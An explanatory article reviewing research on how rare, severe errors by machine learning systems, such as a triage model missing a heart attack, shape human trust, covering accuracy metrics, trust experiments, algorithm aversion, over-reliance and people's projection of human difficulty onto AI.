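# Why Rare, Severe Individual Errors Dominate Trust in Machine Learning Systems

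## Average accuracy, severe errors and trust

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, speech recognition, credit scoring and chatbots such as ChatGPT all work this way. The result is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (a photograph, a patient's record, a question) into an output (a label, a score, a passage of text). Every model is sometimes wrong, and developers usually report how often as a single average over many cases.

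People who depend on a model see its outputs one at a time, and one severe error can undo the trust built by high average accuracy. A severe error is a wrong output with far worse consequences than the system's ordinary mistakes. Psychologists have studied how people react to such errors, while engineers have studied how they arise, how often they occur, and how to repair them.

### How developers train and score a model

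Training needs examples for which someone already knows the right answer. That answer is the example's label, and the properties of the input that the model works from (a patient's age, pulse and symptoms, say) are its features. The model also contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training algorithm changes these step by step so as to shrink the loss, a number that expresses how far the model's output lies from the label. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified form is

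$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(\phi(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ inputs, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters, $\phi(x_i;\theta)$ the model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Training minimises an average because of the division by $N$. Models that sort inputs into classes commonly use cross-entropy as the loss. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9.

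Developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training, since a model can reproduce the answers it was trained on and still fail on new cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a test of medical advice. Two models deliberately fitted to the public part of the test scored almost perfectly on that part, but not on the withheld part. The most common test result is accuracy, the number of correct outputs divided by the number of cases.

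Imagine a hospital that uses a model for triage, which means sorting emergency patients by urgency. The model gives each patient a level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (minor complaint), and it is right in 98 of 100 cases. One day a man comes in sweating, with crushing chest pain that runs down his left arm and an electrocardiogram that any emergency doctor would recognise as a heart attack. The model gives him a level 5.

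The imaginary model's 98 per cent accuracy is generous. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared real triage decisions for children, taking the physicians' ratings as correct. Nurses matched those ratings in 53.1 per cent of cases, while the chatbots ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 matched them in 76.1 per cent and 47.0 per cent.

### Why an average cannot show the worst case

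Suppose the hospital tests its model on 10,000 patients and counts 200 errors, including the heart attack. Ranking that man correctly would have raised accuracy from 98.00 to 98.01 per cent. The case also has little effect on average loss. If the model gave the correct level a probability of 0.001, the case adds 6.9 divided by 10,000, or about 0.0007, to the average. A sprained ankle that the model sent to the front of the queue with equal confidence would add exactly as much, because cross-entropy depends on how confidently the model was wrong and not on what the mistake does to the patient.

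*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a yes-or-no classifier's accuracy equals $1-2R$, where $R$ is the average cost of errors per prediction when a false alarm and a miss each cost one half. ($2R$ is then the error rate.) Anyone who picks a model by its accuracy is therefore treating the two kinds of error as equally costly, whether or not they mean to. In the paper's example of criminal sentencing, maximising accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

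Average accuracy is especially misleading when one class is rare. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, points out that a program which labels every post "not terrorist propaganda" will be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, because almost no posts are. Such a program is useless despite its high accuracy. Errors also tend to cluster. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, describes a hypothetical driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99 per cent accurate but misses wheelchair users every time.

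In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool whose functions include advising people how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 short cases they had written, each in 16 variants. Where a case had a single right answer, the tool was correct in 93.0 per cent of responses to semi-urgent cases and 76.9 per cent of responses to urgent ones, but in only 35.2 per cent for patients who could have stayed at home and 48.4 per cent for emergencies. Its overall accuracy on these cases was 66 per cent (318 of 480 responses), a figure that does not show that 33 of 64 emergency responses advised a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Clinicians call this error under-triage, and it can delay treatment that would have saved a life, whereas the opposite error, over-triage,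 mostly wastes resources.

The emergency figure rests on only four cases covering two conditions, severe asthma and a complication of diabetes, and it depends on how the test was set up. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the original cases through six other models. On those four emergencies, they measured 17 per cent under-triage when the models had to answer with a letter, as in the original test, and 50 per cent when the models answered in ordinary prose. Every prose "failure" was advice to see a doctor the same day, which had to be scored as "24 to 48 hours". The rate of dangerous advice is therefore in doubt. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no under-triage in 128 ChatGPT Health responses about textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta). Rating an obvious heart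 attack as level 5 is an extreme case, not a typical failure of current systems.

### Severity and inexplicability

The severity of an error is easy to confuse with its inexplicability. Severity depends on the error's consequences. An error is inexplicable when an investigator inspects the data, the labels and the features and finds no cause.

A severe error can be easy to explain. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train whose camera model detects adults on the track but not children, because the training images contained no children. This error could kill a child, and anyone who looked through the images would know why it happened.

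An error can baffle a system's developers without harming anyone. Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning*, report that after the spelling corrector of Microsoft's search engine Bing was retrained on new data, its overall accuracy rose but it made some embarrassing new mistakes. It gave a high score to changing the query "Portland or" into "Portland", which dropped the abbreviation for Oregon and could send the searcher to Portland, Maine. The team could not at first see why, because the model had hundreds or thousands of decision trees and millions of training items, far too many to check by hand. They eventually traced the mistake to wrong labels in one training file. Whether an error seems inexplicable therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people have investigated it and with what tools, but its severity does not depend on how well they understand it.

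Researchers do not always distinguish damaging errors from inexplicable ones. Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu's *Debugging Machine Learning Models* defines a "bug" as a test error that is particularly damaging or inexplicable, which at least allows for an error to be one without the other. Work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used as a standard test for image recognition, shows what happens when researchers do not clearly separate the two.

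Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had a panel of five examine all 676 apparent mistakes of one large model. The panel found that 298 of these were correct, unclear or the fault of the original label, which put the model's accuracy at 97.9 per cent, almost exactly that of the imaginary triage model. The panel then rated each of the remaining 378 mistakes separately for the kind of confusion and for severity. Some mistakes confused two similar breeds of dog, for example, and in another the model reported a "desktop computer" because a mouse, a desk and a monitor were in view. The panel rated 40.7 per cent of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

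Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated the sorting of errors and applied it to 962 models. Their program tries a series of explanations on each error and labels it "severe" if none fits. The share of severe errors falls quickly as accuracy rises. Five years earlier, Bertinetto and colleagues had found that image models were making fewer mistakes but that the remaining mistakes were about as bad as before. However, they measured severity differently, as the distance between the right class and the predicted one in a hierarchy of concepts. By that measure, a well-understood error can still be severe. Together, the studies suggest that as image models improve, a smaller share of their errors is hard to explain, which helps whoever has to debug them, but neither study measured harm.

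Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much harm models' medical advice could cause. For 100 real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice, 29 physicians rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm would follow from taking or omitting them, on a scale that draws on the World Health Organization's grades of harm. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The upper figure for the models shows that severe errors need not be rare. The error in the hospital example is both rare and severe, and its rarity makes it hard to catch beforehand.

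### Who sees which errors

The conclusions a person can draw about a model depend on which of its errors they encounter, and groups with a stake in the model encounter quite different errors.

Users see single outputs. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* that a patient who consults a chatbot gets one answer at one moment, never the average answer. They put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots, twice each. The clinical content of the two answers was consistent for 94.0 per cent of questions with the steadiest chatbot and 84.7 per cent with the least steady. Two patients with the same question can therefore come away with different ideas of how good the system is. In the hospital, the user is the nurse at the desk. She will notice a heart attack rated level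 5, because the man is standing in front of her, but she will probably not notice a level 3 that should have been a 2. Glaring errors are therefore overrepresented among the ones she notices.

The affected person is the patient, who never sees the ranking and only knows that he is waiting. With a consumer tool such as ChatGPT Health, the user is the affected person, and no clinician can catch an error before it affects them. Some systems let affected people appeal. For example, an online marketplace that blocks a seller as a suspected bot may accept a photograph of an identity card. Appeals reveal errors that people notice and are hurt by, but hardly ever errors in their favour.

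Developers have the widest view before release. They hold the test cases with their answers and can examine any failure. Vasudevan and colleagues say that, in their experience with deployed products, teams that review failures one by one learn things they would miss in summary figures. After release, developers depend on monitoring and complaints. Buyers, such as the hospital's management, mostly see the seller's summary, though they can insist on a more useful one. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) describes how the validation of HART, a police model that sorts offenders by risk, reported "very dangerous" and "very cautious" errors separately from overall accuracy. The very dangerous errors were the less frequent of the two, which a buyer could not have worked out from the overall accuracy.

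Regulators learn about a model from paperwork, outside studies and incidents. Inspecting a sample of outputs is unlikely to reveal rare, severe errors. If a severe error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one. Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to safety reviews that rely on samples of medical advice. A regulator may well first learn of an error this rare from a news report.

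### Trust and reliance

Psychologists mostly use "trust" to mean a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what another party does. Trust in a machine is a person's willingness to depend on it when they would lose something if it failed. Reliance is behaviour, such as using the system, following its recommendations or paying for it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard account, in which a person's impression that a system deserves trust leads to an attitude of trust, which then leads to behaviour.

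They also stress that people's stated trust often doesn't match their behaviour. Many studies describe people who say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. The reverse also happens. In one cross-cultural study, which had not yet been peer reviewed, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about equally in response to either. A nurse may say in a survey that she distrusts the triage model and still follow its ranking on a crowded night because she has no time to do otherwise. An experiment that records only what people say, or only what they do, would miss this mismatch.

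Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust requires good will or commitment from the one trusted. Everett and colleagues reply that, even if this is right, people treat AI systems as things they can trust, and psychologists have to study what people do. This reply is enough for studying why people turn away from a system, but it does not settle whether their trust was well placed.

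How much people rely on a system also does not automatically match how good it is. In a randomised trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians managed cases with and without AI help. The help improved their plans, but the physicians often left out the AI's good recommendations and still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

The nurse who watched the model send a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue has a better, or at least more vivid, reason to hesitate. Why does that one case matter so much to her when the model got 9,800 others right? A small experiment gives a first hint. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people who saw a classifier make mistakes on easy sentences estimated its accuracy at 66 per cent, when it was really 73. Another question is where the error came from, especially if the patient's record was complete and the training data look sound.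 The developers will also want to know what they can do about it without making the model worse on the cases it already gets right.

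## What one severe error does to trust in experiments

To measure how a single error affects trust, researchers show people a series of machine outputs, one of them wrong, and compare their trust with that of people who saw a milder error or none. Researchers can keep accuracy the same and change only the severity of the error, which nobody could do in a working hospital. But the experiments are less realistic, because nobody is harmed when the machine fails and participants usually see only a dozen or two outputs, whereas the triage model in the hospital example had ranked thousands of patients.

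### One wrong image out of fourteen

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how bad a single error was and when it came. They recruited 390 people online and kept the 364 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw 14 images labeled by an AI classifier, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned the right answer. Some played military operators reporting possible battlefield threats, and others played moderators removing harmful images from social media used by teenagers.

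The classifier made either no mistakes or one, which was severe or minor and came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. There were 16 groups of about 23 people, one for each combination of two settings, two severities and four timings (counting "never"). Freel and colleagues chose the mistakes from 30 candidate images that 117 other people had rated as highly severe or not severe. Every mistake was a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. At the end, participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer 12 questions about their trust in the classifier, such as whether they could always rely on it. The table gives the mean answers for both settings combined.

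| Severity | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

People in the last column saw no mistake, so "severe" and "minor" were only labels for them. The gap of 0.14 between their two means shows roughly how much such figures can differ by chance. Freel and colleagues report overall means of 3.03 for the severe conditions and 3.27 for the minor ones, which evidently include the people who saw no error. Among those who saw one, the means in the table average about 2.92 and 3.27. That gap is a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. A minor error made no visible difference to trust.

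The paper puts the size of the severity effect at a partial eta squared of 0.04. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in trust that one factor accounts for, once the other factors have been set aside. It can be worked out from the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the differences among people within a group. The paper gives F as 4.28 for severity, with 1 and 348 degrees of freedom (numbers that depend on how many groups and participants there are), so

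$$\eta_p^2=\frac{F\,df_1}{F\,df_1+df_2}=\frac{4.28}{4.28+348}\approx 0.012$$

The reported effect size is therefore about three times the one implied by the reported F statistic. The group means fit the larger figure, since a difference of 0.24 between two equal halves of this sample gives an effect size of roughly 0.04. The F statistic may come from a narrower comparison than its label suggests. On either figure, severity accounts for between 1 and 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Most of the variation is between people in the same group, who had seen the classifier perform equally well.

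The evidence about timing is weaker than it looks in the table, where the late severe error appears worst. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no error, the effects of severity and timing were only just statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047, against the usual limit of 0.05), and their combined effect was no longer significant (p = 0.08). In the military setting, a severe error on the last image left trust between 0.74 and 0.91 points lower than in five other groups, but none of those groups had seen a severe error earlier.

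No comparison within the social media setting was significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive more when less is at stake. But when they tested whether severity and timing had different effects in the two settings, they found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.58). Trust in the social media setting also fell after a late severe error, by 0.55 points compared with one of the groups that saw no error. With about 23 people in each group and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, a real drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

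Every participant who saw an error saw the classifier get 13 of 14 answers right, but only severe errors lowered trust noticeably. Even these did not cancel out everything else participants had seen. Average trust was only about 3.3 out of 5 after a faultless run, and 2.72, slightly below the middle of the scale, in the worst condition. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some participants evidently judged the classifier by its one error, but the average participant marked it down by about half a point.

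The experiment also differs from the hospital in ways that could push the result in either direction. Errors in the experiment were not rare, at one in 14. Participants saw false alarms, while a heart attack rated level 5 is a miss. Freel and colleagues left out misses because people in preliminary tests reacted to them differently. The sample feedback in the paper also describes the mistake to the participant as "very minor", so people may not have judged severity entirely for themselves.

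### Algorithm aversion

People can turn away from an algorithm whose errors are ordinary. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this behaviour and reported five experiments in which people avoided a statistical model after seeing it err, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read real data about former applicants and predicted how well each had performed, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, another made 15 predictions themselves with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which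 was a dollar for each of ten predictions within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In the group that saw both sets of predictions, the model was more accurate, missing by 23.1 percentiles on average while the participants missed by 26.7. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They were also less confident in it. Confidence in the model was 2.49 out of 5 among those who had seen only its results and 3.04 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger misses changed people's confidence in themselves much less. It was 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results and 2.70 among those who had seen none, a difference that was not significant.

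People who had seen the model perform were also less likely to bet on it when its advantage was much larger. In two further experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice the size of the model's. The same aversion appeared in another experiment, in which 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. But people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whom an algorithm might replace.

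Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and a human's, and the model did better for 610 of them. Those 610 were still among the least likely to choose the model. Among only the people who saw the model do better, the effect was significant in three of the four experiments that allow the comparison.

None of these experiments depended on a severe error. The model was repeatedly wrong by moderate amounts, and people who had not watched it had no figure for its accuracy. Learning that it missed by 23 percentiles on average gave people new information, and becoming less confident in it was sensible. It is harder to explain why they did not apply the same lesson to themselves. Algorithm aversion therefore shows that people hold errors against a model more than against a person, but not that one severe error outweighs many small ones. Only experiments like the one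 with the 14 images can test that.

### Studies that disagree

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues as finding that people are quicker to lose trust in algorithms after an error, regardless of its context or severity, and more readily excuse the same mistake in a human. This could mean that severity makes no difference, which would contradict the results with the 14 images. It could also mean that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans at every level of severity, in which case severe errors could still reduce trust in an algorithm more than minor ones do.

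Research on robots is also inconsistent. Freel and colleagues cite van Waveren and colleagues (2019) for the idea that once an error passes the threshold of being noticed, trust falls by a similar amount whatever the error. But their own participants learned about every minor error as soon as it happened, and their trust in the classifier did not fall, which counts against a threshold at least for their task. They also cite two studies that disagree about timing. Rossi and colleagues (2017) found that severe robot errors damaged trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end, while Luebbers and colleagues (2024) found that late failures were more damaging.

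Older studies of automation suggest that people may keep using a machine even after it has failed badly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whom Freel and colleagues cite, described participants who still relied on an automatic engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Perhaps they trusted the monitor less but had no better way to watch the engines. Freel and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that people can often see what went wrong with a conventional machine, such as an arm out of alignment, and adjust their trust accordingly, but can't do this with an AI classifier. This is plausible, and it would make inexplicable errors especially damaging to trust, but their experiment did not vary how easily participants could explain the error.

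### Errors that people overlook or follow

A severe error lowers trust only if someone notices it. In the five experiments of *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for the letter T among many Ls. In four of them, boxes marked the Ts that a machine learning model had supposedly found, and the researchers made some of the boxes wrong on purpose. Participants found it harder to catch the model's misses than its false alarms. They did better overall with a more accurate model, but in many cases they were also more likely to overlook a highly accurate model's errors. Warning them about a particular kind of error had very little effect.

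This is over-reliance, the opposite of algorithm aversion. Psychologists also use the term automation bias for following an automated system without enough checking. Over-reliance limits how far the results with the 14 images apply outside the laboratory, because those participants learned after every image whether the classifier had been right, and a nurse doesn't get that feedback. If the model has been right all month, she may check the next ranking less closely, and a patient whose heart attack is less obvious than the one in the example could stay at level 5 without anyone losing trust in the model.

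In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured in the same experiment how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

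In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are shares of all such trials, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public had an estimated 18.2 per cent chance of following it and the cadets 8.3 per cent. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 45.1 per cent of trials for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets.

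The figure for rejection is probably too high, though taken at face value it means people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their total of 1,592 trials for the public is about what 702 people would produce in all the easy rounds with AI advice. If the total includes all those rounds, some of the "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues also note that someone may stick to an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

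The comparison does not show why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. The cadets have training that the public lacks, but they also took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The experiment also did not vary the severity of errors. Participants received feedback on their accuracy in five practice rounds, before any advice came, and apparently none afterwards. Seeing the AI make a mistake is therefore probably not why they rejected its advice. This makes low reliance on a system weak evidence that a past error has damaged trust in it.

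### How trust recovers

The simplest way for a system to regain trust after a severe error is to be right from then on. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, one group saw a severe error on the first image and then 13 correct answers. Their mean trust ended at 2.98, compared with 2.72 for people who saw the severe error last and 3.40 for the corresponding group that saw no severe error. If the first group's trust initially fell to 2.72, the correct answers restored about two fifths of the loss.

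Nobody measured trust directly after the early error, so this remains an estimate. The people who saw the error last filled in the questionnaire with it fresh in their minds, which alone could account for the difference. Participants' comments show that later successes convinced some of them but not others. One person in the social media setting came to see a "bad AI tool" as a "surprisingly really good" one. Another said that getting all the other images right "doesn't mean anything", because the classifier could still make substantial mistakes.

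Giving people some control over a model has a larger effect, at least on whether they agree to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores in a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model was available that missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who could not change the model's predictions, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions completely.

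A second experiment with 1,040 people produced a similar jump, from 47 per cent to 75 and 77 per cent. A third, with 816 people, tested how much control was necessary. Among those who could change nothing, 47 per cent chose the model. The share rose to 71 per cent among those who could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. Most people did not use all the freedom they had. In the first experiment, those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the predictions by 4.7 on average. Unlimited changes had a drawback, because in the second experiment the people who could completely overrule half of the predictions were no more accurate than those who could change nothing.

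In these three experiments, people knew the model's average error but chose whether to use it before seeing it err. A fourth experiment comes closer to testing whether trust recovers after an error. In that experiment, 818 people made ten predictions using a method the researchers assigned, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, those who could adjust the model kept their confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to keep using it.

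The experiments dealt with moderate errors, and an adjustment of 2 percentiles barely corrects a severe one. If the nurse could move each patient up or down by one level, she might be happier to use the triage model, but the man with the heart attack would still be at level 4. The small adjustment seems to make people more willing to use a model without making it much safer. The nurse would need to be able to overrule the model completely, and the second experiment suggests that people who can do this sometimes do it badly.

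People may also give up on an algorithm because they assume it will keep making the same mistake. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found that people think algorithms learn less well than humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the ability to learn to predict personality traits at 5.54 for humans and 4.69 for algorithms. In a second experiment, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80 per cent of the time. They trusted the psychologist more (4.99 against 4.62 out of 7) and thought the psychologist much better able to learn from mistakes.

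A third experiment, with 400 people, varied how the track record was described. Half of the participants read only that 80 per cent of the judgements had been correct. The others read that the figure had been 60 per cent over the first three months, 70 per cent over the first six, and 80 per cent over the first year. Trust in the algorithm was 4.48 with the plain record and 5.00 with the improving one. Trust in the psychologist was almost the same in both cases, at 4.96 and 4.97, so evidence of learning removed the psychologist's advantage over the algorithm.

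Part of this has a more mundane explanation. If the workload was steady, a record of 70 per cent over the first six months and 80 per cent over the whole year implies about 90 per cent in the second half. The improving algorithm was therefore better by the end of the year than the plain record suggested, and people had good reason to trust it more. But the same arithmetic applies to the psychologist, whose improving record made no difference to trust, so the assumption that algorithms cannot learn probably does play a part. Reich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021), in which people forecasting the number of calls to a call centre relied more on an algorithm when they had watched it improve.

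The records in these experiments showed only the overall share of correct judgements. A similar record might well improve the nurse's opinion of the triage model, but she would still not know whether the model now recognises a heart attack.

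## Why an error that no person would make counts for more

A doctor who missed such an obvious heart attack and sent the man with chest pain to the back of the queue would probably be bad at the rest of the job too. The nurse may well reason about the triage model in the same way and conclude from one patient that its other rankings are worthless. Whether she is right depends on whether the cases that are hard for doctors are also the ones that are hard for the model.

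AI systems often have different strengths and weaknesses from people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the example of an earlier version of ChatGPT that passed a business-school course in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Researchers call this unevenness a jagged frontier. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people overlook it because of human projection, the assumption that what is easy, hard or similar for people is also easy, hard or similar for an AI system.

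### Inferring ability from one failure

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, an observer judges an agent (a person or an AI system) by a single number $\theta$, its ability in some field such as mathematics. Each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the agent succeeds with probability $p(\theta,\delta)$, which rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions when they estimate a pupil's proficiency from test answers.

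A further assumption concerns how much one result reveals. Able and weak agents both fail hard tasks quite often, so such a failure does little to tell them apart. Able agents almost never fail easy tasks, so an easy failure is strong evidence of low ability. For a higher ability $\theta'>\theta$ and a harder task $\delta'>\delta$, this means

$$\frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)}\;\le\;\frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')}$$

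Each side is the able agent's chance of failing divided by the weak agent's, for the easy task on the left and the hard task on the right. (The inequality in the paper runs the other way, but the predictions that Dreyfuss and Raux test require this direction.) The inequality reverses for successes, because solving a hard task is better evidence of high ability than solving an easy one.

The observer updates by Bayes' rule. After a failure, the odds that the agent is able equal the prior odds multiplied by an able agent's chance of failing and divided by a weak agent's chance of failing. Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The failure rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

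| Observed failure | Able agents fail | Weak agents fail | Odds afterwards | Probability that the agent is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1% | 20% | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |
| Hard task | 50% | 80% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Any task, if failures do not follow human difficulty | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The last row describes an AI system that is as likely to fail an easy task as a hard one. After one failure on either kind of task, an observer should put the chance that the system is able at 67 per cent. An observer who applies the human failure rates will put it at 17 per cent after a failure on an easy task, which is far too low, and at 71 per cent after a failure on a hard task, which is slightly too high.

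Trust that falls this far also recovers slowly. Success on an easy task is weak evidence of ability, because weak agents succeed 80 per cent of the time and able ones 99 per cent. At these rates, the observer needs to see 15 easy successes in a row before trust returns to 80 per cent. An observer who used the failure rates in the last row would need only six.

People may also project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that an observer attributes to a task for an AI system as

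$$\tilde\delta^{A}=\lambda\,\delta^{H}+(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

where $\delta^{H}$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta^{A}$ its real difficulty for the AI system, and $\lambda$ a number from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). They decline to call projection a bias. Most users know very little about how an AI system works or what its developers trained it on, and human performance is a natural place to start. Judging by a single ability also lets people learn from a few results, whereas someone who kept a separate record for every kind of task would learn much more slowly. Projection leads people astray only to the extent that the system's failures do not follow human difficulty.

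### Predictions about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adult participants who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. It solved 82 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so these scores no longer show what AI can do. The experiment is still a good test of projection, because participants were predicting the answers of a system whose failures did not follow human difficulty.

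In the main experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved various problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups tried the problems themselves first and earned more for accurate estimates. On average, the estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90 per cent on the easiest problems to 65 per cent on the hardest, while those for a random person fell from about 85 to 30 per cent. Participants therefore expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, but with only about half the drop they expected for a person. They overestimated ChatGPT's performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

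Participants then estimated the agent's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw how it had done on a different problem, and estimated again. As predicted, seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered their estimates more than seeing it fail a hard one, but the effect was modest. The regression gives 0.076 percentage points for each point of difficulty, measured as the percentage of people who got a problem wrong. That was 9 per cent for the easy problems and 77 per cent for the hard ones, a difference of 68 points, so an easy failure lowered estimates for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure did. The same calculation gives about 11 percentage points for a human agent.

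These differences are much smaller than the gap between 17 and 71 per cent in the table, but the table is about general ability, whereas participants were judging one hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one problem to a similar one. A failure on a hard problem would then lower expectations for other hard problems, which would hide part of the extra damage from failing an easy problem.

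People apply a failure on one task to only some other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. For instance, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy did little to change whether they expected it to do arithmetic.

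Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the judgements and used it to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs. The mean predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers had collected extra pairs that they expected to change people's minds. But the gap matches a pattern in the survey data.

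Their examples also fit the arithmetic in the table. A correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected of the model on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to. If the nurse starts out thinking well of the triage model, she learns almost nothing new when it ranks a heart attack correctly, but a missed one may change how well she expects it to rank patients with quite different complaints.

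### Too much trust for the same reason

Someone who judges an AI system by a single ability will also be too impressed when it solves a problem that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux modeled a firm that projects fully and must choose between people and an AI system for each of two tasks, one easy and one hard. Suppose the AI is better than people at the hard task but worse at the easy one, so the firm would do best to use it only for the hard task. When the firm sees the AI beat people there, it concludes that the AI has more ability and must be better at the easy task too. Using the AI for only one task is therefore never stable in this model, and the firm ends up using it for both tasks or neither.

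Not using the AI at all is always a stable outcome, however good the AI is, because a firm that has given up on it gets no new results that could show the decision was wrong. The same could happen to a nurse who, after the missed heart attack, ignores every ranking and stops checking whether the other rankings were right.

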